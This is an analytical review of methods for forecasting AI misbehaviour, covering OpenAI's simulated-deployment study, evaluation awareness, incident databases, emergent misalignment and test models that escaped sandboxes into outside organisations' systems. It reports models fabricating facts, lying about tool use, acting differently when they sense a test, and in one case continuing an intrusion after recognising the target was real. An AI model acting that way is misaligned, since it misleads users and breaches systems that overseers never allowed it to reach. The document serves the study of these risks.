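In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, George Washington University physicists Johnson and Huo (2026) propose a formula meant to predict how many good outputs a chatbot will produce before it switches to bad ones. The formula uses the model's internal workings instead of its past results. The journal *Patterns* published the study in October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

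A language model represents text as vectors, or lists of numbers, and the dot product of two vectors measures how strongly they align. Let A be the conversation so far, B a good answer such as "the Earth is round" and D a bad one such as "the Earth is flat". If A aligns more strongly with D than with B, the formula predicts a bad answer at once. Otherwise the chatbot starts with good answers, and under certain conditions it switches after n of them, where

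n = (A·B − A·D) e^(A·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The switch happens only if B·D is larger than B·B. In that case each good answer pushes the conversation closer to a bad one.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small language models, with 18 combinations of model and prompt. Its prediction matched the meaning of the actual output in 16 of them. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13. A lead of three cases is weak evidence, because even if the formula was right every time the two disagreed, two equally good methods would produce a split that uneven one time in four. Both misses involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", a good answer whose words resemble the bad one.

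The largest model had 410 million parameters. Johnson and Huo argue that published results from ChatGPT fit the same pattern, but they could not calculate the formula for ChatGPT because they had no access to its vectors. OpenAI could calculate it for its own models. Even then, the formula would forecast a single conversation, so a developer would still need to know which conversations people will have.

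### When new cases differ from the test

Apart from the physicists' formula, these methods all assume that new cases come from the distribution the developer has already sampled. Extending METR's trend assumes that future models will improve as past ones did. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same pool, and their deployment sets were at most about a thousand times as large as their test sets. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to a new model and that people may use it in new ways because of its new abilities. Releasing a model can therefore change the distribution the forecast depends on.

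Even a small change in the distribution of prompts can ruin a forecast of rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures yet have very different highest scores once the number of prompts is large enough. In one version of the password game, they drew test prompts only from the mildest group and deployment prompts from the others, which raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. Their training reduced the error by about the same factor as before, but only because they had samples of the deployment prompts to train on.

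A confidence interval calculated from the test results reflects only the variation within the sample, so it does not cover the risk that the test prompts differ from actual use. Someone who knows that the test contains no prompts in a certain language, or none that use a new tool, has information that the interval leaves out. The developer can bring the sample closer to actual use by drawing test prompts from real conversations with earlier models, though people may behave differently with the new model.

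## Replaying real conversations to predict misbehavior rates

Williams and colleagues used simulated deployment to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

### The five steps

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
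2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that an AI grader will follow for each kind, and count the replies it flags.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

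If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. No person adjusts it.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment, extremism, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly cover deception, such as inventing the results of a search or claiming to have finished a task. The grader counts a false statement under "Fabricated facts" only if the model's private reasoning shows awareness that the statement is false.

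The study used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI included only conversations from people who allow it to use their data, and left out business customers, its programming tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. GPT-5 was the baseline, so the study has 60 forecasts, one per category for each of the three later models.

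### How blind the forecasts were

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but a developer could not have used the main forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

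After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both favoring the simulation. One had weakened a rival forecast based on OpenAI's ordinary safety tests. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. The table shows how the p-values changed.

| Forecasts | Simulation against the previous rate | Simulation against ordinary tests |
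|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

To calculate these p-values, the team took the difference between two methods' logarithmic penalties in each category, then flipped the signs of these differences in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations at least as favorable to the simulation as the real result. A p-value of 0.66 is no evidence that the simulation beat the previous rate. The team does not treat the 0.047 as confirmation either, because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

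### Predicting the direction of change

The ordinary tests in this comparison are difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They cover nine of the 20 categories. Across the three releases, the real rate of misbehavior in these nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and the tests did so in 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of changes this large.

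Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the tests got two. Three of the tests' six failures concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. In the ten cases that did not concern extremism, the simulation was right nine times and the tests seven. Across all 13 cases, the simulation was right and the tests wrong five times, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same method one time in 16, so the evidence for the simulation is fairly good but not conclusive.

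A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right in 8 and the tests in 9. It is more useful to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a large change. According to the published rates, it predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. It got the direction right in 10 of those 12, but the real rate changed by that much in only 7.

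### Against the previous rate

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across the 60 forecasts. Repeating the old rates would also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures imply a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline. Both were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in the median category. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 categories.

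| Behavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Asking needless questions | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

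The simulation had a lower logarithmic penalty than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was higher. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. Excluding the category for fabricated facts would have given the simulation the lower average, while excluding the one for lying about tools would have put it much further behind. One release is not enough to show which method is better.

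OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the simulation with the previous rate only where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92 percent but does not mention the previous rate. Readers of either could easily miss that, overall, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is to reuse the previous rate.

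For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller ratio error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues explain this partly by a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true rate has barely changed. But part of the split is automatic, because the previous rate's error is exactly the size of the change. Sorting categories by how much they changed therefore also sorts them by how badly the previous rate did. A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 1.45 in every category would have beaten the previous rate in all 11 of the categories that changed more and in none of the other 9.

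The base rate is therefore hard to beat unless something has changed, and the developer needs to know when to abandon it. A large gap between the simulation and the base rate did not reliably indicate when to do so. The two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight GPT-5.4 categories, and the simulation was closer to the true rate in only four.

One improvement would be to simulate the old model as well, then adjust its real rate by the percentage change between the two simulated rates. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3 percent, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Taking 3 percent off GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5. Across the nine categories for which the paper gives both simulated rates, this method would have reduced the typical error from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39. Using the previous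 rate alone as the forecast gives a typical error of a factor of about 1.6.

A plain average of the simulated and previous rates would also have helped. Its excess logarithmic penalty, compared with a forecaster who knew the true rates, would have been about 28 percent lower than that of the previous rates and 47 percent lower than that of the simulation. Most of the gain comes from fabricated facts and lying about tools, where one forecast was far off and the other was close. The typical ratio error would have fallen only from 1.75 to 1.70, because the two forecasts erred in the same direction in 16 of the 20 categories. Both calculations use already known results from a single release, and neither includes human judgment, so neither tests a hybrid forecast.

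### The worst miss

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, a behavior first seen in GPT-5.1 in which the model pretends to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

A simulation can fail because users start asking for different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer real conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

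forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / actual rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem the team has since addressed.

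This is encouraging, because engineers can fix an unrealistic environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2, and people may have used the two similarly. A model with a major new ability could change the conversations far more.

Rates also vary while the same model is in use. For the median category, they varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changes the standing instructions it gives its models. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the latest conversations. A baseline from the last few weeks might also be better than one averaged over months.

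The simulation did better at detecting calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. When the team replayed the release of GPT-5.1, the automated auditor flagged the behavior as new. This was a single success in a retrospective test, and the behavior was fairly common. The team found no new kind of misbehavior in real GPT-5.4 conversations and concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the auditor would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations.

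### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness can ruin a forecast even when the test prompts are well chosen. To measure it, the OpenAI team gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of ordinary test, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Obvious clues gave the tests away, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved homework or people trying out what the chatbot could do.

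The models' private reasoning showed a similar difference. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 percent of tests for deception and cheating, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. It explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of those tests, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. On every measure, the figures for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

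A model that recognizes a test may behave better, worse, or no differently. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then much less often mentioned that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more, which suggests that its ordinary test results looked too good.

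Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They studied how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description had the opposite effect from a wrong one. A forecaster therefore can't correct ordinary test results by subtracting a standard amount for evaluation awareness. Simulated deployment needs no correction as long as the model can't tell it from real use, though a newer model might notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

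### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team tested a public substitute. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in exchange for free access. The team had each new model answer 100,000 of them. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team used OpenAI's own recent conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

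*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones but often too rough for deciding whether to release a model. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the deception-related categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

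WildChat was much less useful for predicting behavior that depends on tools or long tasks. Errors in the six categories most connected with such work were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for that figure, since the average error across the whole deception-related group was 3.6. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had only one or two user messages, so they contain little such work.

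Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This only shows that the two tests agree, because OpenAI can't see how its competitors' models behave in real use. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 may also favor OpenAI's models.

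### Graders, tools and new uses

The same AI grader, based on GPT-5, labeled both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it misses half the harassment in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the measured rate. Someone therefore has to check separately how well the grader detects misbehavior. For deception, the grader also relies on the model's private reasoning, so it will miss more if future models reason less openly.

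Tools are harder to simulate than conversation. An AI agent working on software may have made hundreds of requests to files, websites and other programs that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. It gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services.

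The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that employees at its company had given to Codex. A language model compared real and simulated work and tried to tell which was real. It chose wrong 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator had all the extra information. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehavior rates were also close to its real ones. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but not the results, so it doesn't test this version of the method on a new model.

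The most serious limit of replaying old conversations is that they cannot include requests that only a new ability makes possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and added monitoring. OpenAI also says that its simulations cannot measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

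### Use since the study

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in April, estimates from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies might violate OpenAI's harassment rules. The estimate is hard to check against real use because it excludes the product's other safeguards, which OpenAI expects to lower the rate. OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The simulation also suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms and said it would investigate.

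OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes forecasts from simulated Codex work. Across more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result forecasts the relative safety of the two models, and no comparison with Astra's behavior after release has been found. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's current methods.

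No other developer appears to have published a replication either. The closest thing to an outside check is a six-week review that the research organization Transluce and OpenAI agreed to in November. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

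## Deployment incidents and behavior without precedent

In a simulated deployment, researchers count failures in a known number of replies. Nobody knows how many replies AI systems give across all their uses, so people who forecast deployment incidents mostly rely on databases compiled from news reports.

### What incident databases record

Two of the main databases are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both group news reports about the same event into one entry. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an AI-written summary, dated September 1, of three incidents that took place between April and July. Someone who counts entries by month would record all three as one incident in September.

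The counts depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, and that only a small fraction of the events it covers reach the AI Incident Database, almost all through English-language media. Harms that develop slowly rarely make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a distinct event to report.

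Definitions of an incident also differ. The OECD's monitor includes hazards, meaning dangers that have not yet caused harm. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three of the recorded incidents it discussed might not qualify as incidents, depending on the definition.

The kinds of AI involved in incidents have also changed. In that paper's count, systems deployed by Tesla and Facebook were involved in the most incidents, with 39 and 36 respectively. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. The two studies assign incidents to companies differently, so their rankings are not strictly comparable. Still, a base rate drawn largely from incidents involving cars and social media is a poor guide to how a new chatbot will behave.

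The biggest problem is that nobody knows how many uses lie behind the count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

Suppose use triples, the share of harms that gets recorded quadruples, and harms per use fall by half. The number of recorded harms then rises sixfold (3 × 4 × 0.5), even though each use has become safer.

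Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. The estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the harms estimated for 2025 come from three entries that summarize many cases, one of them based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. Three other entries for 2025 describe safety tests, in which no user came to harm.

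Better data may exist out of public view. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but the authorities who receive these reports do not have to publish them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to build a shared database and have tried to plot incidents relative to use. They doubt that past losses will predict future ones, because models change faster than insurers can collect data.

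### A forecast of the counts

In 2025 a team used the AI Incident Database to predict that incidents could increase six- to elevenfold within five years. According to the team's announcement, *AI Incident Forecasting*, the project came first among more than 35 entries in a hackathon held by Apart Research and BlueDot Impact.

The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, to the yearly totals. These were 149 incidents in 2023 and 215 in 2024, and the median forecast for 2030 was 1,902. The total had grown by 44 percent in the last year of data. Repeating that growth for another six years gives

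215 × 1.44⁶ ≈ 1,920

The forecast is therefore almost the same as assuming that one year's growth will continue until 2030. The "six to eleven" times increase is also measured from the 2024 total, and from the team's own forecast of 302 for 2025 it is only four- to eightfold.

The team checked its method by predicting the number of incidents in 2022, 2023 and 2024 from earlier data. The average error was 15.7 incidents, against 26.4 for a simple rule based on recent growth. All three predictions were too low, and the advantage over the simple rule came entirely from 2024. The team also adjusted the width of its ranges until they contained all three results. Even without that adjustment, three out of three would have been weak evidence, because ranges that each have only a 37 percent chance of containing the result will contain all three about 5 percent of the time.

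The forecast assumes that reporting habits will stay the same. At best, it predicts how many entries the database will contain, which gives little information about how often AI will cause harm and none about any particular model.

Peer-reviewed work on incident trends is scarce. In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to classify trends instead of a forecast. They advise giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

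No resolved crowd question about the number or type of AI incidents has turned up, though one may exist. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, a Metaculus question from the pseudonymous user sandman (2025), concerns a precaution rather than a harm. In October 2025 its 49 forecasters put the chance of such a release at 60 percent, but nobody will know the answer until 2030.

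### The arithmetic of rare failures

A developer can count uses in its own tests. But if a chatbot fails in a certain way once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a random sample of 1 million contains at least one failure is only

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure.

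A sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n conversations is about e^(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so at 95 percent confidence the rate is at most roughly 3/n. After zero failures in 1 million conversations, the rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, which would mean about 300 failures in the next 100 million.

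That limit assumes the grader catches every failure. If it catches half, the limit doubles to 6 per million. The grader can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms in a sample of 1 million, and someone has to read the flagged conversations to find the one real failure the sample might contain.

The calculation also treats conversations as independent, but a faulty update can cause the same failure in thousands of them at once. Tests done the week before the update would not detect it. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could affect many businesses at the same time.

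To forecast from a clean test, a forecaster has to decide which failure rates were plausible before the test. The table gives the chance of at least one failure after release under two standard assumptions. One treats every rate as equally likely. The other, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent.

| Conversations after release | Every rate equally likely | Jeffreys prior |
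|---|---|---|
| As many as in the test | 50% | 29% |
| 10 times as many | 91% | 70% |
| 100 times as many | 99% | 90% |

Knowledge of the product can sometimes show which column to use when the clean test can't. For example, an engineer who knows that the failure requires a tool the chatbot doesn't have could justify a figure far below those in both columns.

It is also hard to tell who forecasts rare events well. Suppose one forecaster says that each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a certain incident, and another says 5 percent. The chance of seeing no incident in 20 releases, or five years of quarterly releases, is 82 percent if the first is right and 36 percent if the second is. Five years without an incident would therefore favor the first forecaster by odds of only 2.3 to 1.

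### Emergent misalignment

Some failures surprise forecasters because nobody had thought to look for them. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious advice, praised Nazis and wrote that AI should enslave humans, though its training examples contained only code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a follow-up at Imperial College London in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports caused it more often.

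Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who had not seen the result. According to Evans, quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones hidden among them, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* refers to apparently the same survey of experts as pre-registered, meaning that the team had set out its plan in advance.

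The survey is good evidence that the result was not obvious, and much better than asking people afterward, when many said they had expected it. But Evans calls it a "little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Ratings of surprise are also not probabilities, so nobody can score them. And the team had a reason to run the survey because the result was striking. A fair measure of researchers' foresight would include the experiments that turned out as everyone expected.

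A statistical forecast would probably have done no better, because there were no earlier cases to count. Evans says that weaker models showed much less of the effect when trained on the same code, so a trend fitted to those models could easily have underestimated the effect in GPT-4o.

The best early evidence came from working with the model and could not have been available to outside forecasters. Betley's team had trained the model for a different project, on whether models can describe their own behavior. When the researchers asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it gave itself lower scores than they expected, so they tested it more widely.

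Once researchers knew about the effect, they could start to forecast it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. Forecasters had to predict whether training a model on a given dataset would make a given misbehavior clearly more common. The test used the five strongest models and datasets not used to fit the forecasting method. The misbehavior became more common in about 22 percent of cases.

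In their own method, an AI first reads the training data and rates how strongly it encourages the misbehavior in question and how broadly it encourages misbehavior in general. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula for probabilities, then combines these ratings with the misbehavior's base rate and the model's tendency to misbehave before training. The ranking score in the table, which is 0.5 for guessing, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the misbehavior increased than to a random case in which it didn't.

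| Forecaster | Ranking score | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| Best of 17 leading language models, without the ratings | 0.65 | not given here |
| Language model trained on past results | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the ratings and rates | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| Formula, given the same ratings and rates | 0.80 | 0.134 |

The "always 22%" row assumes that someone knew the test's base rate beforehand, yet the formula's Brier score is still about 22 percent lower. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did from the same information, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that always predicting the base rate would have scored better. This supports using a fitted formula to combine the information, at least when there are plenty of past cases. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 past cases.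 No people took part, so this was not a test of a hybrid forecast.

Nobody could have fitted such a formula in 2024, because its base rates come from experiments that the discovery inspired. The same is true of a promising method in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which uses measurements of a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict its score afterward. The outcome is also hard to measure consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of emergent misalignment changed substantially when a different judge scored the same replies.

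### Models that reached outside systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their cybersecurity abilities and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company called the event "unprecedented" and said it expected similar ones to become more common.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that in six of 141,006 test runs, its models had gained access to the real systems of outside organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other.

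Forecasters had some warning. OpenAI cites earlier results from the UK AI Security Institute that showed models sustaining long cyber operations. In April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) had reported that a model escaped from a restricted environment after researchers told it to try. Someone following these results could reasonably have predicted that a model would be able to escape, but it was less clear whether one would do so without being told.

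Trends in ability would have been more useful for predicting OpenAI's incident than Anthropic's. OpenAI's models had to overcome the barriers around them, while Anthropic's used basic methods and went through a connection that was already open. A security engineer who knew how often companies misconfigure their systems might have given Anthropic's incident a fair probability without knowing anything about AI. Even an insider could have relied only on a base rate, because nobody at Anthropic or its partner knew about the misconfiguration.

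The models' behavior was also hard to predict from earlier models. The models mostly mistook real systems for part of a test, the reverse of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. The oldest of the three models continued after recognizing that its target was real, whereas the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

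Anthropic's figures are unusual because they include the total number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. However, four of the six affected the same organization in the same exercise, so it may be better to count three incidents. That gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 6.2. Neither rate applies to public use, because the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

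The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic began its review only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and without the review these incidents would probably not have appeared in any database. All of these events happened during testing, so none was strictly a deployment incident, and a forecast made just before a model's public release would have come too late to prevent them.

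### Choosing a reference class

Suppose someone had asked in June 2026 how likely it was that an AI company would report such a break-in within six months. Laplace's rule of succession is one way to get a probability from a short record. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so if an event has happened k times in n cases, the forecast for the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The table applies the rule to three possible reference classes. The last row uses an invented company and gives the chance of at least one break-in over many runs.

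| Reference class | Record | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Half-years since the start of 2023 | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| The April test, in which researchers told a model to escape | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Test runs at a company that has noticed no break-ins | 0 of 100,000 | 50% over the next 100,000 runs |

The first row is based on OpenAI's statement that the event had no precedent. All three classes are defensible, but their forecasts differ by a factor of six. The April test involved a similar ability, but it is a single case in which the model was following instructions. The invented company has many runs, but its record may be clean only because nobody had checked.

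The choice of reference class also affects which failure people expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier research showing that a little extra training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A forecaster who put the insecure-code experiment in that class would have expected the model to help with harmful requests. Betley's team instead found that it volunteered harmful ideas in reply to innocent questions.

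A forecaster can average over several classes, which gives 43 percent in the example above. A crowd may do this unintentionally if its members choose different classes, but people who have read the same reports will often choose the same one. Forecasters need to write down their reference classes before they learn the result, because afterward it is easy to find a class that would have predicted it.

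### Predicting that something unlisted will happen

It may be possible to forecast that some new failure will appear without knowing which one. Suppose there are 30 unfamiliar ways in which a candidate model could fail, each with an independent 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Each specific failure is unlikely, but at least one of the 30 is likely to occur if they are independent. If they all had the same cause and always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be only 5 percent.

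A new failure, calculator hacking, appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but the company found no new kind of misbehavior in real conversations with GPT-5.4. A forecaster who gave each release a 79 percent chance of a new failure would have had an average Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Two releases are too few to judge such a forecast, and OpenAI could have missed a rare failure.

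The experiments by Chen and colleagues are more encouraging. Their rating of how broadly a dataset encourages misbehavior correlated at 0.79 with the number of misbehaviors that became more common, and their formula relied almost entirely on this rating. It seems easier to predict from training data that something will go wrong than to predict what. But all 16 misbehaviors were already on the researchers' list. Chen and colleagues suggest hiding some of them while fitting the formula, then checking whether it still gives a warning. That would be a much better test of whether anyone can forecast unlisted failures.

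Claims to have predicted emergent misalignment are harder to assess. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that Colin Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. According to the post, this was correct but deserves little credit, because so many results would have fit. Others said they had expected strange generalization from AI training for years. Critics replied that some similar predictions from 2022 had held up poorly, including one that models would hide their reasoning in a private code. A broad forecast deserves credit only if the forecaster says beforehand what result would prove it wrong.

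In July, OpenAI predicted that incidents like its own would become more common, and nine days later Anthropic reported three more. Those incidents can't confirm the prediction, because they had begun in April and were over before OpenAI made it.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures observed. If reviewers have found 40 bad replies, and two kinds of failure appear only once among them, the chance that the next bad reply will be of a new kind is about 2/40, or 5 percent. This works only while the model and its users stay much the same, because a change such as a new tool can introduce failures that could not have occurred in the earlier replies.

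Even an accurate forecast of whether some unlisted failure will occur doesn't indicate how serious it will be. A chatbot that misuses its browser as a calculator and a model that breaks into another company's systems would both count. A developer could use a high probability to justify hiring more people to read conversations after release, but would need a separate forecast of severity to decide whether to release the model at all.

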